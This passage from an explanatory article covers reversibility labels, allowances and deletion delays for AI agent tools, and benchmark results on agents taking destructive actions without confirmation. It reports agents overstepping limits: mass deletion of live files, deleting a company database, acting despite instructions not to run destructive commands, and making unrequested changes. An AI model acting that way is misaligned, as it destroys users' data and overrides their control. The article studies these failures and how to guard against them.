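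The labels didn't save people from interruptions. Over 1,209 harmless runs, the system would have asked 1,904 times and the simpler rule 1,895 times.

Some of the most useful results came from trying to undo an agent's changes. In one test, an agent edited a file and a colleague then changed another paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed both the agent's mistake and the colleague's work. Merging the versions kept the colleague's paragraph, but a person had to decide what to keep when both had changed the same line.

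In another test, the researchers closed a browser tab containing an unsaved draft and then reopened it. Of the browser versions they tested, Chromium and Firefox restored plain text, but Safari did not. All three lost a draft in a formatted-text editor. Any single label for "close tab" would therefore be wrong for some users.

### Reversible harm and irreversible junk

Finding out whether an action can be undone still takes much less work than estimating its harm. Railway could have learned that its API had no undo by deleting an empty volume and trying to recover it, and the result would have applied to every customer. To estimate the harm, it would have needed to know what data each customer stored, who depended on that data and what other copies the customer had. The labels also avoid most of the computation that relative reachability requires, because somebody writes one for each tool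 instead of checking which future states each action makes unreachable.

But many irreversible changes do no harm. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes an accident in which a developer asked an agent to rebuild a test copy of his files. The old copy contained links to his live files, and the agent followed them while clearing it out. It deleted about 55,550 files, of which about 7,300 were meant to be deleted and 48,218 were live. (The story rests on a Reddit post that has since disappeared.) Both kinds of deletion were irreversible, so a label based on reversibility would not have distinguished them. A charge per file high enough to save the live files would also have stopped the clean-up the developer wanted.

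An allowance could have limited the loss. If the developer had expected about 7,300 deletions and told the software to stop at 10,000, he would have lost at most 10,000 live files. He could have set that limit without putting a value on any file, though he would have had to estimate how many files the job should delete.

Disclosure causes the opposite mistake when a measure looks only at stored data. Suppose an agent emails a patient's medical record to the wrong person. It can delete its copy and restore the mailbox, but the recipient has still read the record. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put messages to outsiders in R4 even when the sender can delete them. The same rule covers an email confirming a meeting with a client, so an agent that handles correspondence would need approval for almost everything it sends.

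Reversible actions can do serious harm too. PocketOS got its data back, but that didn't undo Saturday's disruption to the rental firms. The favours study identified harmful changes by reversing them and checking that the absent team's tests then passed, so they were all technically reversible. A system that checks only for permanent effects might have allowed them all. Waghmare and Sufi say that their labels shouldn't replace a judgement of how serious an action is.

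Railway's 48-hour delay makes a deletion reversible instead of charging for it. Suppose one deleted volume in 1,000 is worth £100,000 and the rest are worthless. The expected harm from a permanent deletion is then £100. If owners notice 90% of mistakes within two days, the delay reduces that to £10, leaving aside the disruption while the data is missing. The delay is worth having if it costs less than £90 per deletion. Two more days of storage will usually cost far less, so the company doesn't need a good estimate of what its customers' data is worth.

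### Tests for destructive actions

Developers can also test how often an agent does something destructive without permission. Abdelwahab says that Railway continually tests its own agent against real cases and holds destructive operations for the user to review, but his post includes no test scores.

Academic tests do give some figures. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built a simulated office in which every tool has a label showing whether it only computes, reads, makes a correctable change, or does something destructive. They count sending an email as destructive because the recipients have read it. The agent must propose any destructive action and wait for the user's agreement. A program can then replay each run and count the violations without anyone having to judge the harm.

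A small open model, Qwen3-4B, made 94 destructive calls without confirmation in 498 tasks. It asked for confirmation before about two-thirds of deletions but rarely before sending an email. It also changed things unrelated to the request in 10 per cent of tasks. After training on correct examples, it made no such violations in the same kinds of task, and on a harder set the rate fell from 0.15 to 0.003 violations per task. These figures come from a model far smaller than the one that deleted PocketOS's database. Kovalenko and Redchych also cite ClawsBench, a test of office agents that found unsafe actions in 7 to 33 per cent of runs, even with all the supporting software meant to help the agents.

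The improvement carried over only partly to an online shop with unfamiliar tools, where the destructive actions were buying, cancelling and refunding. The model had apparently learned to ask before using particular tools rather than before doing anything irreversible. Adding each tool's effect to its description helped only a little.

An agent can therefore be shown an accurate label and still act without asking. Crane's agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user requested them. He concluded that the API and the access token have to enforce the restriction, so that it applies whether or not the model follows its instructions.
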